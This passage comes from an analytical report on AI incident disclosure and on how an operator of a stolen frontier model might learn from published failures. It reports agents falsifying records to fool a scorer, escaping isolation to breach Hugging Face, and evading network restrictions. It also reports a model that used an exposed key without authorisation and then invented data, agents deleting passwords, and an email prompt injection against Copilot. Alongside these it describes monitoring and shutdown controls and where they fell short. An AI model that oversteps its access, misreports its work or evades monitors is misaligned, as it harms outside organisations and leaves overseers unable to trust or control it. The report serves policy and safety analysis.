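| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Market surveillance authorities |

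Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave New York's deadline when she signed the law in December 2025. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of the following:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
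4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A test designed to produce such deception does not count.

The first item means that stealing weights does not by itself trigger a report under SB 53. If a group steals a model and runs it quietly without hurting anyone, the developer has no duty under this clause, even if it knows about the theft. New York has adopted the same definition. The EU's definition covers a theft only if it leads to one of the listed harms. However, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to tell the European Commission's AI Office within five days about a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of weights. Customers and other users might still hear nothing. A developer also cannot report a theft it has not noticed.

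The Hugging Face breach caused no known death or injury, so the clause on loss of control would not apply. The clause on deception might apply, because agents falsified records and ExploitGym measures hacking skill rather than deceit. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could disagree about whether this counts as deceiving the developer and whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

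Little of what developers report under these laws will reach the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. An operator could learn from it that certain kinds of failure had occurred, but probably not which model was involved or what had caused them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the EU, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to authorities and not to the public.

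### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to describe their material risks in public filings, meaning risks a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filings both before and after the event.

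The researchers used language models to sort incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked the models' work against that of human coders. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In 44.5%, it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, and in 5.2% it did so only afterwards.

The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that system failures cost the company money, while harms that are spread across the public rarely do. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

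An engineer learns very little even from a match, because a general sentence saying that AI agents may make errors can count as disclosure of a whole category of incidents. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%. The study also leaves out companies not registered with the Commission, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Investor filings are therefore a much worse source than a system card for the holder of a stolen frontier model.

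### Whether developers should publish less

Hostile groups can also read all these documents, which is the main argument for publishing less. A secret operator could use OpenAI's investigation, for free, to get more reliable work out of a stolen model. Criminals without a stolen model could imitate what the agents did, and OpenAI expects attackers to start using coordinated groups of agents soon.

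The risk of disclosure depends on what a developer publishes. Working instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw help an attacker immediately, so developers have good reason to withhold them. OpenAI reported the flaws in JFrog's software to JFrog and helped it check the repairs. Prompts that defeat a model's refusals are dangerous when available to people who use the model as a service, but they give a thief little help, because a thief can remove the refusals by further training.

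Causes, test conditions and failure rates mainly help people who want a model to do what they intend. These include a secret operator, and if its purpose is harmful, a more reliable model will serve that purpose better. But the same information may also prevent accidents that would hurt outsiders. For example, if the operator learns from the Hugging Face breach to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' systems, those companies benefit.

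When developers don't disclose a model's failures, lawful users have more to lose than a secret operator does. There are far more of them, and most cannot inspect the model or run tests on the scale that OpenAI and METR did. A state body with a stolen model might find many of the same failures by itself, but a small hospital using the model through a hosted service probably could not. Researchers also lose, since METR's different explanation of the agents' motive became public only because OpenAI let outsiders read the transcripts and publish what they found.

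There is also some evidence that publicity makes companies behave more safely. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. They also cite an audit that publicized gaps in the error rates of AI companies' systems, which the companies then narrowed. Neither case concerns frontier models, so this is only modest support.

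On balance, developers should publish the model version, test conditions, failure rates and causes, but withhold working attack details at least until a fix is available. Nobody has measured how much hostile readers gain from these disclosures, and a finding that they gain a great deal could change this judgement.

Companies also withhold information for reasons unrelated to theft. OpenAI limited METR's quotations from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. METR admits that while drafting and editing its report, it was aware that the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. None of the three laws requires a developer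 to publish such an investigation.

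## Applying a public lesson to a stolen copy

To prevent a failure reported in somebody else's model from happening in its own copy, a secret operator has to notice the report, judge whether its copy shares the fault, find the cause, change something, and check that the change worked. Developers and researchers have documented how they do this, and any account of how a secret operator would fare is an inference from their experience.

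In a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, someone asked a model a routine question about earnings in a California county. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the model found an exposed access key and used it without authorisation. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source. Like this model, agents quite often take actions or read data that the person who set the task never permitted.

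### Noticing the report

OpenAI discovered the county case on 25 May. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the disclosure on 16 September, 114 days later. OpenAI now aims to publish within six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and within 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer. A stolen copy could therefore run for months with a fault that its developer already knows about.

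The public reports are few enough for one person to read them all. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October.

Recognising that the records belong together is harder, because their terms vary. OpenAI files the county case under "misalignment". Researchers write about "overeager" agents, "authorization drift" and "delegated-scope violations", and American government agencies have introduced the term "control incident". A search for any one of these terms would miss much of the rest, so the reader needs to know the field well enough to see that they describe related behaviour.

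Some warnings also go only to the organisations affected. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations whose security controls its agents had bypassed or whose systems they had otherwise affected. Only a few general examples from these notices are public.

### Judging whether the copy shares the fault

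Published reports often describe a model that the operator does not have. A group that had stolen GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have found that much of the autumn's news was about Astra and unreleased research models. On 20 September, for example, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax reports that OpenAI will not resume training that model and plans a new run instead, so perhaps nobody outside the company will ever use the version involved.

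The evidence conflicts on how to correct for the age of a stolen copy, so an operator would have to test its own. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on 648 tasks, each with a laborious permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. More capable models overstepped more often, and frontier models did so at rates of 43% to 61%. This suggests that an older copy would overstep less than the newer model described in a report. But in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of several agents sharing infrastructure, some newer models declined to overstep, though not reliably and for reasons other than the action being out of scope.

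Version mismatch also means that the stolen copy keeps faults the developer has since repaired. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o after three days. A copy stolen during those three days would have kept flattering its users for as long as the thief ran it unaltered. Reports of such a fault would probably stop after the repair, because the developer's customers would no longer encounter it. An operator might mistake the lack of new reports for evidence that the fault was rare.

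Even a short public report can be enough to write a test. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority, from sources that included news reports, online forums and research papers. For each case, the researchers recorded the instruction, what the agent did and which action went too far, then used these records as the starting point for test scenarios. A secret operator could do the same with the county case by asking its copy for data that the copy could reach only with someone else's key.

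If the copy used the key, the operator would know the copy shared the fault. The operator would learn less from a pass, since the test might lack whatever triggered the original failure. OpenAI said in its first statement on the Hugging Face breach, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, that the models were running with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. A copy that still had its normal refusals might therefore behave differently.

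### Finding the cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are present before the agent receives a task: its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to the task and include its wording, the tools available and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. The term describes visible behaviour and does not imply that the model thinks like a person.

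Nobody has published a full analysis of the county case, but the framework suggests what might have gone wrong:

| Group | Possible cause | What public information can support | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training rewarded answers however the model got them | A general suspicion, if the developer has described similar problems in training | Training records, change logs and access to the system |
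| Contextual factor | A key was within reach, and the request set no limits on sources | Often a good deal, because reports tend to describe the task and the setting | The full request, the agent's permissions and the material it read |
| Cognitive error | The model did not register that finding a key is not permission to use it, or it did and went ahead | That an error occurred, but seldom which one | The model's reasoning and a log of its actions |

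Several causes can be present at once, and each suggests its own remedy.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what public information can and cannot reveal. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data. The researchers could infer from public advisories that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email or to stop the data from leaving. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but would do little about the second. The researchers would want logs and the model's reasoning to tell which had occurred, although they warn that this reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

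A secret operator could log everything its copy did, repeat a task as often as it liked and examine the model's internal calculations, which most customers of a hosted service cannot do. But it would not have the developer's training records or change logs, and it might not have the scaffolding. It could therefore study contextual factors and cognitive errors in its own set-up fairly well, but would mostly be guessing about system factors that arose in training.

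*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what an operator could learn by changing one part of the set-up at a time. The researchers gave coding agents ordinary jobs, such as tidying a folder that held rubbish, project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

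Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The weights were the same, so the difference must have come from the software around them. Changing the model within a single product also moved the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. An operator that blamed every failure on its stolen weights would often miss causes in the surrounding software.

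A failure can still be hard to reproduce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the American standards institute, said AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. A single test in which the failure does not recur is therefore weak evidence that the stolen copy is free of it.

### Changing something

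Some remedies are ways of running an agent that anyone can adopt after reading about them, but others are things the developer owns, which a reader can't get from a description.

| Remedy | Can a secret operator copy it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and a list of approved network destinations | Yes | The operator controls its own machines |
| Isolation from other systems | Yes | The same |
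| Human approval before risky actions | Yes | It needs people who understand what they are approving |
| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Yes | Ordinary storage can do this |
| Monitoring of the agent's activity | Only the idea | The operator must build and staff its own |
| The developer's output filters | No | They run on the developer's machines |
| Retrained weights | No | They come with a later version |
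| Outside auditors and government advice | No | Asking for them openly would reveal the operator |

The practices in the upper half of the table are already public. Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment* lists isolation, limited privileges and keeping a human in the loop among the measures American officials recommend. In October, three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, added ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the agencies' advice to design controls assuming that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

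There is some evidence that such practices work. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, agents in the product that asks before continuing overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other products. An operator could copy this design without changing the weights, though the agent would get less done unattended.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport without being asked, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help plan a trip budget. A rule that requires approval only for purchases and deletions would miss data overreach.

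Restrictions also solve only part of the problem. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, controls outside the model removed the harm that came from overstepping, but an agent could still misreport its own state while staying within its scope. The county case involved both overstepping and misreporting. Blocking the key would have stopped the unauthorised access, but the model invented its figures after it failed to get the real ones, so a block might have led it to invent them sooner.

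Reducing that tendency would probably require retraining the model. OpenAI's proposals include cleaning up training tasks and penalising models that exploit the training environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A secret operator could read these proposals but would have to supply the tasks, scoring and computing power itself. Changing the model could also make it perform worse, as some edits did on several benchmarks in research cited by Ezell and colleagues.

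Monitoring is easier to imitate, but it is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers at OpenAI. Staff are expected to pause a suspicious run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's layers of protection, including alignment training, monitoring, and a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI built that control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so a stolen copy would not include it.

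Financial Express notes that OpenAI now publishes reports even when it has not fully corrected the behaviour. Readers get the warning earlier, but without a complete fix to copy, they have to design their own.

### Checking that the change worked

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the agents' recorded activity. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Replaying the activity is a good test of whether the monitor would have caught that incident, but it requires the original recording, and a secret operator would have only the published extracts.

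OpenAI had the logs, the staff and a recent disaster to learn from, but its check still missed gaps that it found only after another incident. When the agent reached the outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Mediafax reports that OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some, an agent had reached the outside service, but its failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it had not.

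A secret operator would probably rely on its own tests, and a faulty copy can easily pass a small number of tests by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that after a repair the copy still misuses a key in 1% of the tasks where it could. The chance of seeing no misuse in 100 independent tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The operator would need to run about 300 tests to bring that chance down to 5%. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the real work.

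A group's own tests may miss the fault because of how they are worded. In a set of paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the request stated exactly what it was allowed to do. When they removed that statement and changed nothing else, it overstepped 17.1% of the time. A group that tests with careful instructions could therefore see no failures, then encounter them in everyday use when someone gives the agent a brief request that leaves out the limits.

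The group also needs evidence that does not come from the agent, since a model that invents earnings figures could also invent a record of good behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists what the agencies want operators to verify before restarting agents after an incident, including monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms. A competent operator could run these checks in private, but it would have no outside auditor to notice what its staff missed.

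### What an operator has to know already

All five steps draw on knowledge that the public reports do not contain. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends largely on related knowledge the firm already has. One study they cite found that students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language.

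They were writing about companies and innovation, so applying the idea to a secret operator is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because an engineer who has trained models will get more from a report about training rewards than an engineer who has only used models.

A well-staffed state operator might have such engineers, security specialists and enough computing power to run thousands of tests. It could then attempt all five steps, including some retraining. But secrecy could make this harder. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, and they stress that the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanations. If a state programme did not tell its analysts which model it was running, they could not know which reports mattered. If it told the engineers but cut them off from other researchers, they might miss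 what the rest of the field had learned.

A small criminal group would more likely adopt only the simple operating practices. It could hire an expert, but Cohen and Levinthal argue that outside experts are of limited use until they know the organisation's systems and needs. They also describe "lockout", in which an organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to understand later developments. A group that learned just enough to run a stolen model could find the reports harder to use with each new generation of models.

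These are tendencies, and being large does little to make up for a lack of knowledge. A criminal group with two good machine-learning engineers might do better than a large ministry with none.

### Whether the operator wants the lesson

An operator could understand a report and still decide not to act on it. Either kind of group would want to stop its agents from inventing figures or deleting its own files, but would have less reason to care if an agent used a stranger's key to get the right answer. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, models completed about 86% of the analysed tasks at least once without overstepping, but the researchers had designed the permitted routes to take more effort. Staying within scope therefore takes extra work, and the benefit may go entirely to outsiders.

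A criminal group that uses a model to break into systems would be unlikely to train it to respect authorisation in general, but would still want it to keep to the targets the group had chosen. The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an operator has ordered. Lessons about overreach can reduce the group's accidents without reducing the harm it intends.

A state might have more reason to restrain its agents, because an intrusion into the wrong country's systems could cause a diplomatic crisis. But it might also be in a hurry and tolerate overreach that produced results. No direct evidence shows how either kind of group would choose. Cohen and Levinthal argue that organisations with little absorptive capacity tend to look for new methods only after a failure of their own. This suggests that a small group would often ignore a published warning until the same failure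 had harmed it.

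## Whether reading others' failures can replace reporting one's own

A secret operator that read and acted on every published warning would still tell nobody about its own failures. How much it loses by staying silent depends on how well organisations learn from others' failures and on what they gain by reporting their own. Researchers have studied this kind of learning in launch organisations, railways, banks and surgeons, all of whom worked lawfully. Nobody has tested a group that reads the record and adds nothing to it, so any conclusion about a secret operator is an inference from these studies.

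### Rockets

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied orbital launches from Sputnik 1 in October 1957 to March 2004. *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), a Winnipeg Agilist blog post that quotes their paper at length, puts the total at 4,663 attempts by 36 organisations in nine countries. It reports 443 failures and *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports 426, so between 9% and 10% of launches failed. Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an outcome, to see how past successes and failures affected later launches.

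Organisations improved after both their own and others' failures. The researchers found no significant evidence that organisations learned from successes, whether their own or others'. According to strategy+business, organisations still had 89% of the knowledge gained from failures a year later, but only 34% of the knowledge gained from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 70% of what was learned from failures would remain after three years, compared with 4% of what was learned from successes.

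This is encouraging for a one-way learner, since an organisation could benefit from another's failed launch. But University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal". Each organisation could therefore know about nearly all the others' failures, whereas many AI failures never reach the public record.

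Desai's own example shows how easily an organisation can overlook a near miss. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulation during launch but completed its mission. NASA knew about the loss but did little to investigate. The following year insulation broke off Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. A special commission then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. A secret operator might also neglect its own near misses, and no commission would make it re-examine them after a disaster.

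### Railways

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analysed the accident costs of America's largest freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate its managers would consider satisfactory. A railway whose rate was far from that level benefited less from its own experience and more from other railways', while one whose rate was close to it tended to refine what it already did.

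By analogy, an operator whose stolen copy worked about as well as expected might pay little attention to the public record, even if the copy had a serious fault that had not yet caused trouble. The operator would also find it hard to know what to expect, because the AI databases have no measure of use comparable to the train miles by which analysts can divide a railway's accident costs.

Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to the same industry and period to study how railways learned from accidents. A railway could analyse its own accidents, copy another railway's response to one, adopt recommendations from an outside agency's accident investigation, or follow regulations based on patterns across the industry. The railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own. They learned from others' accidents through the agencies' recommendations and the regulations.

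This suggests that a published failure becomes much more useful once an independent body has worked out what other people should change. A secret operator could follow that advice as well as anyone. But no agency would investigate the operator's own accidents, and no advice would exist for a fault in the stolen copy that nobody else had reported.

### Banks

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, asked whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks or thrifts (savings institutions) failed or nearly failed. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own geographic market improved its chances of survival more than those elsewhere.

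An organisation that uses the same model for similar work is probably an AI operator's closest equivalent to a local bank, so a group with a stolen copy could learn most from that model's paying customers. A report about a different model doing different work would be more like news of a distant bank.

The finding on near-failures helps a reader of AI incidents less, because so few near misses enter the record. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The operator would see its own near misses, if it recognised them, but very few of anyone else's.

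### Surgeons

The surgical study is the most detailed of the four and the least encouraging for somebody who only reads about others' failures. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009 as they learned a new form of heart bypass, done without stopping the heart. The researchers analysed 6,516 operations and counted one as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened about 3% of the time. They allowed for the patient's age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and changes over time.

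Converted into odds, their main results are as follows:

| Earlier experience | Change in the odds that a later patient dies, per earlier case |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own failures | 19% higher |
| The surgeon's own successes | 0.7% lower |
| Failures of other surgeons at the same hospital | 3.5% lower |
| Successes of other surgeons at the same hospital | No significant effect |
| Failures or successes at other hospitals | No significant effect |

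If a patient's risk of dying is 3%, ten earlier failures by colleagues would bring it down to about 2.1%. But the estimated effect is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 7% reduction in the odds of death per failure to a 0.3% increase, so it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, from psychology. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, such as a very sick patient, and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon may therefore look harder for a lesson in a colleague's failure than in their own. The researchers did not observe this reasoning directly, but they found that surgeons learned more from their own failures when their colleagues had also had more failures. This suggests that reading about others' failures could help an operator face its own.

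The last row of the table matters most here because a secret operator, like a surgeon at another hospital, can never watch others at work or ask a colleague what happened. However, KC and colleagues included other hospitals only to check their main result, and they did not know which failures each surgeon had heard about. Surgeons may have learned nothing from deaths elsewhere because nobody told them. Readers of a published AI incident do hear about the failure, so the surgical result may understate what they can learn.

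### How far to trust these results

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* gives a reason to be careful with several of these findings. The paper applied the field's standard method, which predicts each outcome from the number of earlier successes and failures, to generated strings of 1,000 random outcomes. No learning could have taken place in these strings, but the method usually found significant learning from failure.

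We can see part of the problem by cutting such a string after every failure. Each piece, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends in a failure, so the failure comes when the piece's count of successes is highest. Successes then seem to lead to failure, and the calculation offsets this by making past failures look protective. Running totals also drift over time, which makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

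The researchers then applied the standard method to American liver transplants. It again suggested learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the method produced from random data. When they looked instead at what happened after a patient died within a day of surgery, the risk for the centre's next patient was 0.74 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1%. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

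They list the launch, railway and heart surgery studies among those with similar designs but do not claim to have refuted them. The distortion would make one's own failures look helpful, so it cannot easily explain why the surgeons did worse after their own. It should also affect findings about other people's failures less, because those failures do not divide up an organisation's own results in the same way. Running totals could still make the borderline result for colleagues look stronger than it is.

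Overall, the studies support the claim that organisations can learn from others' failures, but they don't give a figure we could apply to a secret operator. They also suggest that a reader learns more when the failure happened nearby and when someone independent has explained it.

### Failures that a reader never sees

The management scholar Denrell argued in 2003 that a person who studies only the organisations still in business will see too few failures (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Companies with bad strategies either close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce.

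Suppose 100 organisations let AI agents work unattended and another 100 review every step. In the first group, half gain 10 units of value each, and the other half lose 10 each and stop using agents. Every organisation in the second group gains 1. Unattended work gains nothing on average, so reviewing is the better choice. But anyone who looked only at the organisations still using agents would see gains of 10 from unattended work and 1 from reviewed work, and would probably choose wrongly.

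Incident databases partly correct this bias because they collect failures that success stories leave out, but they still miss many that organisations preferred to hide. A reader who combines them with companies' accounts of what worked still can't tell how common failure or success is. Denrell also argues that people misjudge the causes of success even when they know as much about the organisations that failed as about those that succeeded.

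A good result can also hide a bad process. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors*, call this a spurious success, and a bad result from a sound process a spurious failure. If the unauthorised key in the county earnings case had led the model to the correct figures, the user might have been happy, and nobody would have had a failure to report. An operator that judges its copy only by results would count such a task as a success.

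### Why silence looks free

Anyone can benefit from the public record without contributing to it. Economists call this free riding. The same problem arises when companies share information about cyberattacks. Each company would like to learn from attacks on the others while keeping quiet about attacks on itself, but if they all keep quiet, there is nothing to learn from.

To see why an organisation might stay silent, let c be the cost of reporting a failure, r the value of whatever the report brings back to the organisation, and b the average benefit to each of n other readers. The organisation gains by reporting only if

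r > c

but everyone taken together gains if

r + nb > c.

Suppose a report costs an organisation $2,000 in staff time, brings it nothing back, and saves each of 1,000 readers $10. The report would save readers $10,000 in total, but an organisation that cared only about its own costs would not write it.

For a secret operator, c also includes the risk of exposure. If a report had a 1% chance of exposing an operation worth $100 million to the group, that risk alone would add $1 million to the cost. The group would stay silent even if it could gain a great deal from reporting, so its silence doesn't show that it has little to gain.

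A private sharing scheme can exclude members who never contribute, but the public databases have no such rule. The free-rider argument is therefore right that the operator can stay silent and still read them. However, silence does the operator no harm only if r is zero, and for some failures r is well above zero.

### What a report can bring back

An organisation that makes a failure known might get four things in return:

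| Possible return | From the public databases | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Links to similar cases | Yes, though anyone can search for them without reporting | Other affected organisations, if they compare evidence |
| An outside diagnosis | No, because editors only summarise what their sources establish | Investigators with logs and access to the model |
| Correction of a mistaken explanation | Sometimes, if later coverage contradicts the first account | Investigators or the developer |
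| A repair | No | The developer, or the maker of the faulty software |

**Links to similar cases** are the benefit of reporting that reading others' reports comes closest to replacing. But a reader can find only cases that are already public, while an organisation that publishes its own report may later hear from others with the same problem. Even a well-informed reader can miss a connection. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were probably investigating the same event only when they compared credentials. A secret operator could have read Hugging Face's announcement, but it could not have compared evidence with anyone.

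A diagnosis depends on somebody following up the report. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on whether a report should contain enough information to establish the cause or only flag an event that deserves investigation. The European Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. A company that filled it in and heard nothing more would learn nothing new about its failure.

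An organisation working alone may find it harder to correct a mistaken explanation than to come up with an explanation. If companies are like the surgeons, they will tend to blame circumstances when something goes wrong. Without METR's investigation, OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face might have gone unchallenged. A secret operator could ask a separate internal team to challenge its conclusions, but that team would answer to the same leaders and would have no cases from other customers to compare.

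A paying customer who reports a fault in a model often wants a repair most. A secret operator would gain much less from reporting the fault, even if it could do so safely, because the developer's repair would not reach a stolen copy.

None of these benefits is certain. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users even though some of its own testers had doubts, so an outsider's complaint might well have had no effect. The one dependable reward the AI Incident Database offers contributors is a place on its leaderboard of submissions, which is of little use to a group in hiding.

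A secret operator could still encourage its staff to report errors to each other, provided it let them talk freely about their work. Winnipeg Agilist quotes a passage in which Madsen and Desai cite evidence that people report more errors in organisations that do not punish failure, and that these organisations have fewer serious failures.

### Having nobody outside to notice

An organisation that never files a report may still have many outsiders who notice its failures. If a bank uses a model to answer customers' questions and the model quotes the wrong interest rate, a customer may complain. If the bank ignores the complaint, the customer may go to a regulator or a newspaper. The bank has given up whatever it could gain by reporting, but it still finds out that something is wrong.

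A secret operator that used its copy only for internal work would have no customers who might tell it about a failure. This loss is separate from losing the benefits of reporting, because an operator cannot report, investigate or repair a failure that it does not know about.

Yan and colleagues (2025), in a study of cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of production incidents. This is the best available figure on how much people's reports matter. AI providers typically run several layers of monitoring. Fast filters check inputs and outputs as they pass through, slower programs examine the exchanges the filters flag, and others periodically review the logs. Even so, Sidhu and colleagues take the figure as evidence of systematic gaps in automated monitoring.

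They give two reasons why monitors miss problems. The signs of a failure may be spread across several companies, such as a cloud provider and a business that builds the model into its own product, so no single company sees enough of them. Some harms are also too diffuse for a system's provider or user to detect, and come to light only when the people affected complain to the company, go to the police or talk to the press.

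A secret operator would not necessarily miss 38.3% of its failures. The people who reported such failures may have included the cloud companies' own engineers, and a secret operator would have engineers too. Production incidents may also include outages, which any operator would notice quickly. But the secret operator's monitoring would probably be worse than a large cloud company's, which would leave more failures for people to find.

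### Which loss is larger

As an illustration, suppose that monitors would catch 62 of 100 failures and people the other 38, as in the cloud services, and that outsiders would catch half of those 38. An operator without outsiders would miss 19 failures and know about 81. Being unable to report those 81 would be as great a loss as missing the 19 if nearly a quarter of the reports would have taught it something useful that it could not have found by reading.

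That seems a lot to expect, because the databases contain no diagnoses and few incidents get an investigation like METR's. But if outsiders were only a tenth of the people who noticed failures, the operator would miss about four failures, and useful answers to about 4% of its reports would make up for them. Nobody has measured the outsiders' share for a group like this.

The calculation also treats a failure the operator misses as no worse than one it sees but cannot explain. A missed failure is usually worse, because the operator carries on as before, whereas after seeing a failure it can at least restrict the model or stop using it for that task. Having no outsiders to notice failures is therefore probably the larger loss, though this varies with the kind of failure.

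Neither loss matters much when a failure is obvious and happens on the operator's own machines. If an agent deletes a shared folder, the staff will soon notice, and they can already learn from published cases to narrow permissions and improve backups. Reading can also largely replace reporting when many models fail in the same way, as when they invent legal citations. The operator would probably learn nothing new from one more report of an invented citation.

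The lack of outsiders matters most when an answer is wrong but plausible, or when other people bear the harm. Suppose a state body uses its stolen copy to summarise foreign documents, and the model occasionally invents a detail. The analysts may know from the public record that models do this, but they cannot tell from it which detail in a given summary is false. A lawful company that sold the same summaries would have customers who knew the subject and might object. Without such objections, the analysts may trust the model more with each mistake they miss.

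A secret operator's inability to report faults matters most when a fault is visible, recurs, and comes from that particular model's training. The operator's staff can see that something is wrong and may have read everything published about similar faults, but unlike a paying customer, they cannot ask the developer about it. They would have to experiment with their copy until they found a remedy, or avoid the tasks that trigger the fault.

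## How a secret operator's failures can still become public

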